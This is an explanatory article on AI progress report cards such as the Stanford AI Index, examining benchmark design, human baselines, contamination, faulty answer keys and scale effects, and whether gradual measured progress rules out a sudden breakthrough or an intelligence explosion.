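# AI progress report cards such as the Stanford AI Index, and whether gradual progress argues against a sudden breakthrough

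## What AI report cards are, and the argument drawn from them

An AI report card is a periodic publication that gathers many measures of artificial intelligence, some of activity in the field and some of what the systems can do. The best known is the Stanford AI Index, which a team at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes about once a year. The ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, came out in April 2026. Its nine chapters cover topics including research, technical performance, medicine, education and public opinion.

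Such publications tend to show AI systems' scores rising on one test, then on another. Some readers conclude from this gradual progress that a sudden breakthrough is unlikely. They also conclude that an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid growth in AI capability as AI systems improve AI systems, is unlikely. They may be right, but their reasoning depends on several assumptions that people seldom state.

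### Where the Stanford AI Index came from

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford launched in December 2014. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, designed the study, and he and his wife Mary endowed it. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, describe a plan for a new panel of experts to reassess the field and its effects on people about every five years for at least a century. The first panel, with 17 members, reported in September 2016 on how AI might change life in North American cities by 2030.

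AI100 reports every five years, and the people running it soon wanted figures more often. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, conceived the Index. He assembled a steering committee of Raymond Perrault from the research institute SRI International, Erik Brynjolfsson from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. Their first report is dated November 2017. In the Stanford News announcement, *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, Shoham said that people were "flying blind" when they talked about AI because they lacked the data to judge what was going on, and that he wanted a "fact-based measuring stick".

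The same announcement likened the Index to gross domestic product and the S&P 500 share index. The comparison is a little generous, because each of those is a single number calculated from amounts of money. The first AI Index had at least 18 series, including conference attendance and the error rate of speech recognisers, which can't be added together because they have no common unit.

The publication has grown a lot since then. The 2019 edition tracked three times as many data sets as the one before. No edition is dated 2020, so the 2026 report is the ninth rather than the tenth. All four original committee members still serve on the steering committee, and Perrault is now one of its two leaders.

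### What the first edition measured

Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) sets out the original division of the data into four parts:

- Volume of activity covers the "how much" of the field, such as attendance at conferences and investment in startups.
- Technical performance covers the "how good": how well computers can understand images, for example, or prove mathematical theorems.
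- Derivative measures relate one trend to another. They include an experimental "AI Vibrancy Index", which combines trends in academia and industry to gauge how lively the field is.
- "Towards Human Performance" lists areas in which AI systems had come close to people or overtaken them, and discusses why such comparisons are difficult.

The authors also printed comments from a range of outside experts, to add the interpretation that the data lacked.

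The most striking figures measured activity. According to Stanford News, active AI startups had increased 14-fold since 2000 and venture capital investment sixfold. Academics were publishing nine times as many AI papers as twenty years earlier, and enrolment in Stanford's introductory machine learning course had grown 45-fold in thirty years.

Paper counts, enrolment and investment measure effort or enthusiasm rather than ability. A paper adds to the count whether or not its method works. Enrolment reflects what students think will get them a job, and investment reflects what investors hope for. Effort usually helps, so effort and ability may well move together over the long run, but they can also diverge for decades. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that AI funding recovered somewhat in the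 early 1980s and that the number of research groups had grown. A 1985 report card that counted those groups would have shown an increase. Yet the typical AI program still ran on a machine that performed about a million instructions per second, much as in 1960. Moravec thought the field "marked time" for thirty years because it lacked computing power.

In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, developers released fewer notable models than in the year before, but test scores rose in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics. Anyone who used the number of models to measure progress would have got its direction wrong. The parts of a report card that matter to the question of a sudden breakthrough are therefore technical performance and the comparison with people, though the rest is useful for other purposes.

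### Three kinds of report card

Report cards differ in how much their makers do to the data. The AI Index is a collection of charts. Its editors choose the data series and comment on them but leave readers to form an overall judgement. The co-chairs of the 2026 edition write that the data "does not point in a single direction" and invite readers to decide for themselves. A composite index combines many test scores into a single number, as the research group Epoch AI does with 41 tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. An expert synthesis summarises the evidence in words. The most prominent, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reviews the research on what AI can do and what risks it poses, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Unlike a collection of charts, which leaves forecasting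 to the reader, a synthesis can include a judgement about the future, and this one does. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically", the last if, for instance, AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

### Benchmarks, baselines and the frontier

Most of the evidence on ability comes from benchmarks. People use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI systems. MMLU-Pro, for example, has over 12,000 questions across many subjects, with ten possible answers per question, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly.

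To make such a score meaningful, report cards often compare it with a human baseline, the score of a chosen group of people on the same benchmark, which they treat as 100%. The baseline depends on who those people are and how they took the test. Stanford HAI cites LongBench v2, a benchmark of expert-level questions about very long texts, on which human experts got 53.7% right and the best model 57.7%. The experts had fifteen minutes and might have done much better with more time, so the result shows only that the model beat experts working under that limit.

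The frontier is the best result any model has achieved up to a given date. A line tracing it can rise or stay level but never fall, because a weaker new model doesn't change the record. Part of the steady upward look of these charts comes from that definition.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates one system from another. MMLU-Pro was near saturation in early 2026, when the fifteen leading models all scored between 87% and just over 91%. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. After that, the line on the chart goes flat even if the models keep improving, and the makers of report cards have to bring in a harder test. A chart that covers a decade therefore combines different benchmarks, each of which is informative for only part of that period.

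In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument rests on this loop, in which the product of research takes over the research, and does not require earlier progress to have followed any particular pattern. The same is true of modern versions of the argument, in which AI systems automate AI research.

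### Hornigold and the rising tide

In January 2018 the writer Thomas Hornigold went through the first AI Index and said he expected a "gradual rising tide" of AI ability over the next few years, not a sudden explosion.

Plenty of evidence at the time supported him. Machines had beaten the best people at chess, at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and most recently at Go, and were close to human performance in recognising images and speech. But each of these achievements came from a separate system. Shoham himself said in Stanford News that computers still lacked the common sense "or the general intelligence of even a 5-year-old".

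The AI100 panel had also given a reason to expect piecemeal progress. According to Grosz and Stone, its members held that every application needed years of focused research and "a careful, unique construction". Grosz and Stone add that driving a car and folding the laundry call for quite different algorithms, though people are tempted to think that a system that can drive should also be able to fold. If engineers have to build every skill separately, task-by-task progress is almost the only kind possible.

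That described AI well in 2018, but it is less accurate now. Bengio and colleagues assess general-purpose models, which can write, program, answer scientific questions and handle images. One new model of this kind can change many of the measures on a report card at once. Those measures may still change gradually, but the engineering reason to expect that is much weaker than it was.

The tide was Hornigold's inference. The AI Index did not predict one, and it declined to estimate when general intelligence would arrive. It presented itself as a starting point for measuring progress rigorously, which is less than a theory of how progress happens. Hornigold also limited his forecast to a few years. He made it in January 2018, so it covered the period up to the early 2020s. Extending it to 2027 or 2030 creates a new and bolder claim, which it would be unfair to attribute to him.

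Others drew a different conclusion from the same charts. BloombergQuint's *Artificial Intelligence Still Isn't a Game Changer* (2017), a commentary published the week after the report's November date, concluded that researchers were hardly closer to replicating human intelligence than they had been decades before, because current methods relied on the "brute force" of computers and on the available training data. This claim is about how close the field is to human intelligence, while Hornigold's was about how fast it is progressing, and one can hold either without the other. The Index's own editors have not always described progress as gradual either. The first top takeaway in the 2026 edition is that AI capability "is accelerating", and *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford's own summary of that edition, describes a field "hitting breakthrough capabilities". These descriptions are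 also interpretations. The main figure Stanford HAI gives for the acceleration is one year's steep rise on a coding benchmark, which is not enough to establish that the rate of progress has changed.

The water in Hornigold's phrase goes back to Moravec, who asked his readers to picture a "landscape of human competence" slowly flooded by computers. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. Around 1950 the water began to cover the lowlands, where human calculators and record clerks had worked, and by the late 1990s it had reached the foothills. The physicist Max Tegmark redrew the landscape in his book *Life 3.0* in August 2017, with height standing for how difficult a task is for computers and sea level for what they can do, as the website LifeArchitect records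 in *AI: The Great Flood*. This put the image back in circulation a few months before Hornigold wrote.

Moravec's paper contains one very good example for the gradual view. Chess programs improved from a rating of about 800 in 1956, which he equates with an infant's play, to over 2700 in 1997, the level of a world champion. This took a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves machines could examine. Anyone with a chart of those ratings could have seen the champion's defeat coming years ahead. It still came abruptly for Garry Kasparov, who beat IBM's Deep Blue in their 1996 match and lost to an improved version in May 1997.

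The paper as a whole, though, is an odd source for a reassuring metaphor. Moravec expected the water to cover the highest peaks within another half century, and suggested building arks. He also thought progress had been very uneven. After the thirty-year standstill, the computing power available to an individual AI program rose from about 1 million instructions per second in 1990 to 30 million in 1994 and 500 million in 1998. He estimated that a machine would need about 100 trillion instructions per second to match a human brain, and predicted that home computers would reach that speed before 2030. For the estimate, he took the computing power that robot vision needs to do the work of the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, and multiplied it by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's.

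### The gradualist argument in four premises

Hornigold made a modest remark about the near future. The general version, the gradualist argument, infers from gradual, task-by-task measured progress that a sudden breakthrough is unlikely at all. To reach that conclusion one needs four premises:

1. The report card measures capability fairly.
2. Measured progress has been gradual and has come task by task.
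3. Gradual measured progress leaves no room for a sudden breakthrough.
4. Nothing will change the process that produces the progress.

The argument first requires benchmarks that measure ability fairly, because a smooth trend on a poor benchmark proves little. Stanford HAI concedes that its main comparison covers tasks "that can be structurally evaluated" and may miss much of what real use demands. It also assumes that companies report their own models' results accurately, although independent testers have sometimes found lower ones. Such errors can make models look better or worse than they are. The gradualist argument is damaged if no benchmark covers an important ability, because that ability could improve suddenly without changing any score.

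Whether progress has been gradual depends on the earlier trend one compares it with. In a single year the leading models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI. That gain was a discontinuity only if it was far above what the earlier trend predicted. Researchers usually express the size of a discontinuity in years of ordinary progress. The "task by task" half of the premise seems better supported. A Google system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right only about half the time.

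Whether a gradual past is evidence of a gradual future depends on what counts as a sudden breakthrough. If it means a discontinuity, a long record without one is evidence against it, since a field prone to jumps should have produced a few. A careful gradualist needs to claim only that this record makes a breakthrough less likely, which is weaker than the premise as stated. But many people who worry about a breakthrough mean an acceleration, a lasting rise in the rate of progress, which can happen without any jump. Computing hardware is an example. According to Moravec, computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. During that time, engineers warned more than once that the growth was about to end.

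That history also bears on the assumption that the process will stay the same. Growth continued as computing hardware changed from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, which gives the gradualist some reason to think a new method need not break the trend. Good's loop would be a different kind of change, because it would replace the people who do the research. Human researchers, using computers as tools, made nearly all the progress in the first nine editions of the AI Index, and a trend from those years can be extended only as long as research is still done that way.

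## How the Stanford AI Index compares machines with people

The gradualist argument depends first on the report card measuring capability fairly. In the AI Index, that depends heavily on one chart near the start of the technical performance chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The chart shows AI results from 2012 to 2025 on eleven benchmarks, each as a percentage of the human score. Most of the lines climb to the human mark or past it, which gives the clear impression that machines are catching up one task at a time.

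### How the team makes the chart

The method has four steps:

1. The AI Index team chooses the benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, they take the score of the best model in each year.
3. They divide that score by the human baseline for the same benchmark.
4. They plot the result as a percentage. At 100% the model is level with people, and at 105% it is 5% better.

If *s* is the model's score and *b* the human baseline, the plotted value is 100 × *s*/*b*.

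OSWorld tests AI agents on 369 computer tasks, such as handling files or working across several applications. Computer science students completed 72.35% of the tasks, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, completed 66.3%. That is about 92% of the students' score, so the model belongs at 92% on the chart. The best earlier models had completed roughly 12% of the tasks, which becomes 17% on the chart. The line therefore rises 75 points, although the score rose by only 54.

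The division also limits how high a line can go. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so the plotted value can't exceed 100/*b* as a fraction of human performance. For GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts scored 81.2%, the limit is 123%. If a line flattens a little above the human mark, the reason may be that AI systems already answer nearly all the questions correctly.

### How 77% became "near 100%"

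Stanford HAI uses a result from SWE-bench Verified to show acceleration. This benchmark gives a model a body of software and a description of a real problem with it, and the model has to write a working fix. Stanford HAI writes that performance rose from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. But a timeline of model releases in the same chapter lists OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at about 76.3% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2%, and a later leaderboard in the chapter has the top model at 76.8% in February 2026.

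These figures don't contradict each other. The ones around 77% are raw scores, meaning the share of problems the model solved. The rise from 60% to nearly 100% appears in the discussion of the main chart, where all scores are relative to human performance. Stanford HAI makes this explicit in the list of takeaways at the front of the full report, where it writes "near 100% of meeting the human baseline".

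The chapter doesn't state the human baseline for SWE-bench Verified. If a raw score of about 77% is close to 100% of the baseline, the baseline is probably around 80%. The 60% for 2024 would then be a raw score of about 48%. So the best models of 2025 nearly matched the human baseline but still failed almost one problem in four.

The summary on Stanford's own website, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), leaves out the human baseline and gives the rise as "from 60% to near 100% in a single year". The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* also omits the baseline, with a rise "from 60 to nearly 100 percent". Some smaller outlets kept it, and Doolpa's *Stanford AI Index 2026* includes the words "of human baseline performance". Anyone who read only the shorter version would reasonably think that models could now repair almost any software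 problem in the test, and that the raw score had risen by 40 points, when the rise was probably nearer 30.

### Who the people are

The 100% line represents a different group of people on each benchmark. The table below shows the best scores in the 2026 edition beside the human baselines. The fourth column is the best score divided by the human baseline, which is how the AI Index team calculates the values in its chart.

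| Benchmark and task | Best model | People | Model relative to people | On the main chart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: PhD-level science | 93.0% | 81.2% (expert validators) | 115% | Yes |
| MMMU: college-level questions with images | 88.2% | 88.6% (best human expert) | just under 100% | Yes |
| WebArena: tasks on websites | 74.3% | 78.2% | 95% | No |
| OSWorld: tasks on a computer | 66.3% | 72.35% (computer science students) | 92% | Yes |
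| Video-MMMU: learning from educational videos | 66.0% | 74.4% | 89% | No |
| GAIA: multistep questions for an assistant | 74.5% | 92% | 81% | No |
| ClockBench: reading analogue clocks | 50.6% | 90.1% | 56% | No |

On MMMU a model has to match the best expert to reach 100%, while on OSWorld it has to match students. If the team had used a typical expert for MMMU, the same model would probably have scored well above 100%. Neither choice is wrong, but two lines crossing 100% in the same year doesn't mean that AI has reached the same level in both subjects.

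Some baselines also rest on very few people, so the date on which a model "passes humans" depends partly on who took the test. SimpleBench, which is not part of the main chart, has over 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, and its human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine participants without specialist knowledge. Its makers used to point out that these people beat every model they had tested, including Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9%, but have since struck out that claim. The difference was 1.8 points, and it would have vanished if one of the nine had scored 16 points lower.

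The point where a line crosses the human baseline matters less to the question of a sudden breakthrough than people tend to assume. Moving the baseline changes the year a line reaches 100%, but not what the models can do or whether they improved in a jump.

### Which benchmarks and which models get in

The first AI Index, published in 2017, admits that researchers tend to start tracking a field once it has made good progress. This makes overall progress look greater than it is, because fields with little progress are missing from the charts.

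The 2026 chart seems to have the same bias. Stanford HAI names only two of its eleven benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, as ones where AI is still below the human baseline. The table above includes four benchmarks that the team left off the chart, although the chapter gives a human baseline for each. The best model is below people on all four. Clock reading would have appeared at 56%. Some of the four may have been left off because a test that is only a year old has no trend to draw, but WebArena results go back to 2023.

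The people who design new tests can introduce a bias in the other direction. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions to which nearly 1,000 specialists contributed. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected it if a model got it right. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored 2.7%, when chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests. The design therefore produced the low initial scores, and perhaps a little of the later rise. A model that can answer a question correctly half the time will sometimes fail it during screening, so the question goes into the exam. The same model later gets it right on half of its attempts without having improved.

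These biases don't cancel out. Tests tend to enter the collection when models have begun to do well on them or when a designer has made sure that models do badly, and they stop being useful once scores saturate. Either way, readers mostly see lines going up. The chart is good evidence that AI has improved a great deal on the tasks it includes, but rather poor evidence that AI has improved at a similar rate on everything.

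The team's use of the best model on each benchmark also makes the machines look more capable than any one of them is, since the leader on one benchmark may be near the bottom on another. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rating in the Arena, a popularity ranking described below, but it read only 8.9% of the clocks in ClockBench correctly, while GPT-5.4 High read 50.6%. Also, when many models score within a point or two of each other, the top one usually owes some of its lead to luck.

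Recording one value per year is a more serious problem for the gradualist. Points for 2024 and 2025 don't show whether the score rose steadily or jumped when a particular model came out, even if the chart joins them with a straight line. On MathArena, which tests models on new mathematics competitions, the best accuracy rose from about 83% in November 2025 to 97% in December. An annual chart would have spread that rise over the whole year.

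### The AI Vibrancy Index

The first edition's AI Vibrancy Index averaged the number of AI papers, enrolments in AI courses and the amount of investment, after putting all three on a common scale.

If the scale sets each series to 1 in the starting year, and papers then double, enrolments triple and investment quadruples, the index rises to (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3. All three series measure effort rather than ability, so the index shows how much the field's activity has grown since the starting year. The human-baseline chart compares the ability of machines with human performance, a standard from outside the field.

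Averaging also lets gains in one series offset losses in another, so a boom in investment could hide a fall in the number of papers. The human-baseline chart has its faults, but it keeps its eleven lines separate, so readers can see when one lags. Stanford HAI still uses the idea of vibrancy in its Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which compares 36 countries.

### What Arena ratings add

The AI Index relies on the Arena, a website formerly called LMArena, to compare companies and countries. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The Arena uses thousands of votes to calculate ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players.

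In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. A year earlier, the top four were about 97 points apart. Stanford HAI takes this as evidence that the leading models are converging. It also concludes that the gap between the United States and China has effectively closed, because the best Chinese model was only 39 points, or 2.7%, behind.

Expressing the 39-point gap as a percentage is meaningless, because only differences between ratings matter on an Elo scale and the zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave each prediction the same but shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%. It is more useful to convert the gap into expected votes. Under the standard chess formula, a model that leads by *d* points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes, which is about 56% for a 39-point lead. In May 2023, the best model whose developer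 kept its internal parameters private led the best freely downloadable one by 174 points, which corresponds to about 73%.

An Arena rating also depends on what voters can judge. They may prefer a longer or more stylish answer to a correct one, and two models of very different ability will look equal to someone who asks both for a birthday poem. Some of the convergence among the top models' ratings may reflect these limits. Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford HAI, argue that companies can gain an advantage by testing variants privately before a public release, and that training on Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from the Arena. Since the Arena has no human contestants, its ratings can't show how close any model is to people. They are a useful ranking of models by public preference, but they give little help with the question of a breakthrough.

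### Good at exams, bad at clocks

Outside the main chart, the 2026 edition describes very uneven abilities. The best accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam rose 30 points in a year, from under 10% to 38.3%, and the best accuracy on OSWorld reached 66.3%. But on ClockBench, which has 720 questions about 180 clock designs, the best model read the clock correctly 50.1% of the time (the headline figure; the body of the chapter gives 50.6%), compared with 90.1% for people.

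When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, compared with one to three hours for the models. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which researchers gave models extra training on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands, apparently because they had learned the familiar styles rather than how to read a clock.

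The 12% success rate that Stanford HAI reports for robots on "real household tasks" comes from a simulation, BEHAVIOR-1K. Its designers asked people which chores they would like robots to do and built 1,000 of them into virtual homes. The best team in a 2025 competition fully completed 12.4% of the tasks it faced, or about 26% with credit for partly finished ones. Stanford HAI contrasts the 12% with a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, which also runs in simulation. The contrast is therefore between short manipulation tasks with 100 demonstrations each and long chores that involve moving around a home. Neither number measures how often a physical robot would succeed in a real kitchen.

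According to Doolpa, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were above 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by April 2026, so the chart's 38.3% was out of date when the edition appeared. Stanford HAI judged that models were still well below people at writing rigorous mathematical proofs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) lists among recent advances some AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. It also mentions a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Neither result compares models with people directly.

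Models' problems with vision have lasted longer. *HumanSightBench* (2026), also from November, has 2,876 short questions that test visual tasks people find easy, from reading text to following moving objects, and it reports consistent weaknesses in the models it covers. Their difficulty with analogue clocks was apparently part of this wider problem.

Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, measured how often leading models fail at easy things. Their benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam. The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single attempt. When Kelly and colleagues required models to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, the average for the same five fell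 to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%.

Some of that fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors occurring at random, will get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. The lower figure measures the same weakness as the single-attempt score, but in a form closer to what a user cares about. All five models solved every family at least once in four attempts, so they lacked consistency rather than basic ability.

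Kelly and colleagues also chose their questions in a way that lowers the scores. At least one of five models had to fail each original question at least once in four attempts, and reviewers had to find the failure absurd. This excludes easy questions that every model answers perfectly, so the results exaggerate how often these models get easy questions wrong in general. The pattern of errors is still informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less there than it did with text.

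This unevenness partly supports the gradualist view, because it is further evidence that progress comes task by task. But it makes any overall figure for how close machines are to people less reliable. A model's improvement from 97% to 99.5% on single attempts would also hardly show on a chart, but people deciding whether to leave it to work alone would notice, because its chance of getting four in a row right would rise from 88.5% to 98%.

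### Contamination and selective reporting

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, in which case its score overstates its ability.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examines this for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which the main chart shows models at or above the human level. When the researchers reworded the questions, the accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 in law and in ethics. In another experiment, 72.5% of the questions triggered signs of memorisation. Models kept most of their score after the rewording, so the 72.5% shouldn't be read as the share of their score that they owe to memory. But a seven-point loss is enough to cast doubt on a narrow lead over people.

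A planning test in the AI Index supports the same conclusion. Researchers scrambled the task descriptions so that the problems looked unfamiliar but were otherwise unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 21 of the 45 block-stacking tasks before the scrambling and 12 after it, while LAMA, a conventional program that searches through possible moves, solved 28 both times.

Contamination mainly affects older tests, because their questions and answers have been online the longest. It could make a trend look steadier than it is if scores keep rising slowly as more copies of a test enter the training data. Some newer benchmarks avoid most of the problem. MathArena tests models on competitions soon after they take place, and the legal benchmark CaseLaw uses court decisions issued after most models' training ended.

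Selective reporting is harder to deal with. The AI Index takes many scores from the companies that make the models, and they can choose how to run the tests and which results to publish. In 2025, critics faulted Meta for using special variants of Llama 4 to improve its leaderboard rankings, and some suspected that it had trained on test questions. Meta disputed the claims.

The test set-up can change the result even without any bad intent. The timeline in the 2026 edition lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but the model scores 71.4% on the leaderboard in the same chapter, which includes only results from one standard agent program. An agent program is the software that lets a model read files and run commands, and a company will pick one that suits its own model. The difference of almost six points is as large as the spread among the top ten models on that leaderboard.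 A chart that mixes company figures with standardised ones can therefore show progress that comes partly from better set-ups. This effect is too small to reverse a 30-point rise, but it could change the order of the leading models.

### Faulty questions

Stanford HAI lists "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations" among its main findings. The rates range from 2% for MMLU's high-school mathematics to 42% for GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. But the accompanying figure's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which is different from the share of invalid questions in a benchmark. If that share were over two-fifths, a benchmark's scores would mean very little.

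The data come from Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They wanted to find bad questions without having to read thousands of good ones. Their method starts from the assumption that a model's total score sums up its ability. If so, models that do well overall should also tend to do better on each individual question. A question that weaker models get right and stronger ones get wrong breaks the pattern and deserves a closer look. Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by how suspicious they were, and experts reviewed the top fifty in each. Then:

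Precision@50 = (invalid questions among the fifty most suspicious) / 50

This measures how many of the questions the method ranks as most suspect are actually faulty, not the share of faulty questions in the whole benchmark.

The percentages in the AI Index don't fit that definition. With fifty questions, each one is worth two percentage points, so every result should be an even number, but the figure in the 2026 edition includes 9%, 23% and 31%. All nine values make sense as counts, and 42 out of 50 is 84%, exactly the maximum that Truong and colleagues report. Stanford HAI seems to have printed the number of bad questions as if it were a percentage.

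Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of the 997 GSM8K questions that Truong and colleagues used, or about 9%, as ambiguous or as having a wrong answer key, although elsewhere in the paper the figure is about 5%. An expert guided by the new method found another 16, which would bring the total to about a tenth. The share is much higher if one also counts grading errors, where the software rejects a correct reply because of its format. In one case it accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". About 30 of the first 100 questions had some fault, and nearly all of these were grading errors. Those errors come from one leaderboard's software rather than from the mathematics problems, and a better grader would remove them.

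So the 42% figure misdescribes the benchmark, but the worry behind it is sound. After a revision of GSM8K, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest place to second from the top. Errors like these in a benchmark usually make strong models look weaker than they are, because a model that reasons correctly loses the point, whereas contamination makes models look stronger.

Harder tests also have wrong official answers, possibly at a higher rate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 multi-step physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible. The paper that introduced the exam, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), lists a July 2025 study whose title says that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

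The way the organisers chose the questions may have contributed to this. They kept those that the models got "wrong", but a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is faulty. Questions with faulty keys were therefore more likely to pass the difficulty check than sound ones. If the error rate in those physics questions held for the whole exam, a model that answered everything correctly would score only about 84%, and its line on a chart would level off there.

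## How the choice of scale can hide or create a jump

The same improvement can look steady on one scale and sudden on another. Even a benchmark with sound questions and a sensible human baseline can therefore leave open whether progress has been gradual. Four small calculations show how this can happen without anyone making a mistake.

### Averages hide jumps

Suppose a report card tracks twenty tests. Every three months, the best model's score on a different one jumps from 0 to 100 within a month. Each jump raises the average by 100/20 = 5 points, so the average, plotted once a quarter, rises in a straight line for five years. Twenty tests that each rose five points a quarter would produce the same line, so nobody could tell from the average whether the individual scores had jumped or risen gradually.

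A steady average rules out a simultaneous jump on most of the tests, because that would raise the average steeply, and this gives gradualists some support. But a jump on one test moves the average by five points whatever the test measures. If that test measured the ability to do AI research, the five-point rise would be a poor guide to the consequences.

Language models provide a real example. Developers train them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and measure their error as a "loss" averaged over a huge number of predictions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an early study in which this average fell smoothly as models grew, while some individual skills improved abruptly. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one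 with 175 billion got 80%.

### Ceilings hide acceleration

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the relation between score and capability with an S-shaped curve, which flattens near 0% and near 100%. In its simplest form it is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the difficulty of the test. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%.

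A model at *C* − *D* = 2 scores 88.1%. If it gains one unit of capability over the next year, it will score 95.3%, and if it gains two, 98.2%. Doubling the pace of progress therefore adds about three points to next year's score. If the model had started at 50%, the same doubling would have added 15 points (88.1% instead of 73.1%).

A three-point gap is also hard to tell from luck. On a test with 200 questions, the difference between scores of 95.3% and 98.2% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it would fail the usual test of statistical significance. A few errors in the answer key could also eliminate it.

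The same problem occurs at the bottom of the curve. GPT-2 was a much better model than the original GPT, but Ho and colleagues point out that both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A chart of that benchmark would have shown no progress between them.

One remedy is to convert scores into log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. This turns 88.1%, 95.3% and 98.2% back into 2, 3 and 4. But it only works if the S-curve is the right one, and it magnifies small errors near the top, where going from 98.2% to 99% counts as 0.6 of a unit. Ho and colleagues, whose method also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, avoid the ceiling by linking tests of different difficulty.

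### Strict scoring creates jumps

Suppose a task has fifty steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If it has a 90% chance of success at each step, it completes the task 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5% of the time. A gain of nine percentage points on a test of single steps would therefore appear as a gain of 60 points on a test of whole tasks.

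Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this arithmetic round and ask how long a task a model can manage. If *p* is the accuracy per step and *s* the success rate one wants, the longest manageable task has about

*H* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*)

steps. For a success rate of 50%, a model with 90% accuracy can manage about 7 steps, one with 99% about 69, and one with 99.9% about 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps. Hence their warning that short tests may give an illusion of slowing progress.

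The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues found that the first assumption fails in practice. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word, but by the fifteenth, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because a model with mistakes in its history was more likely to make another. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

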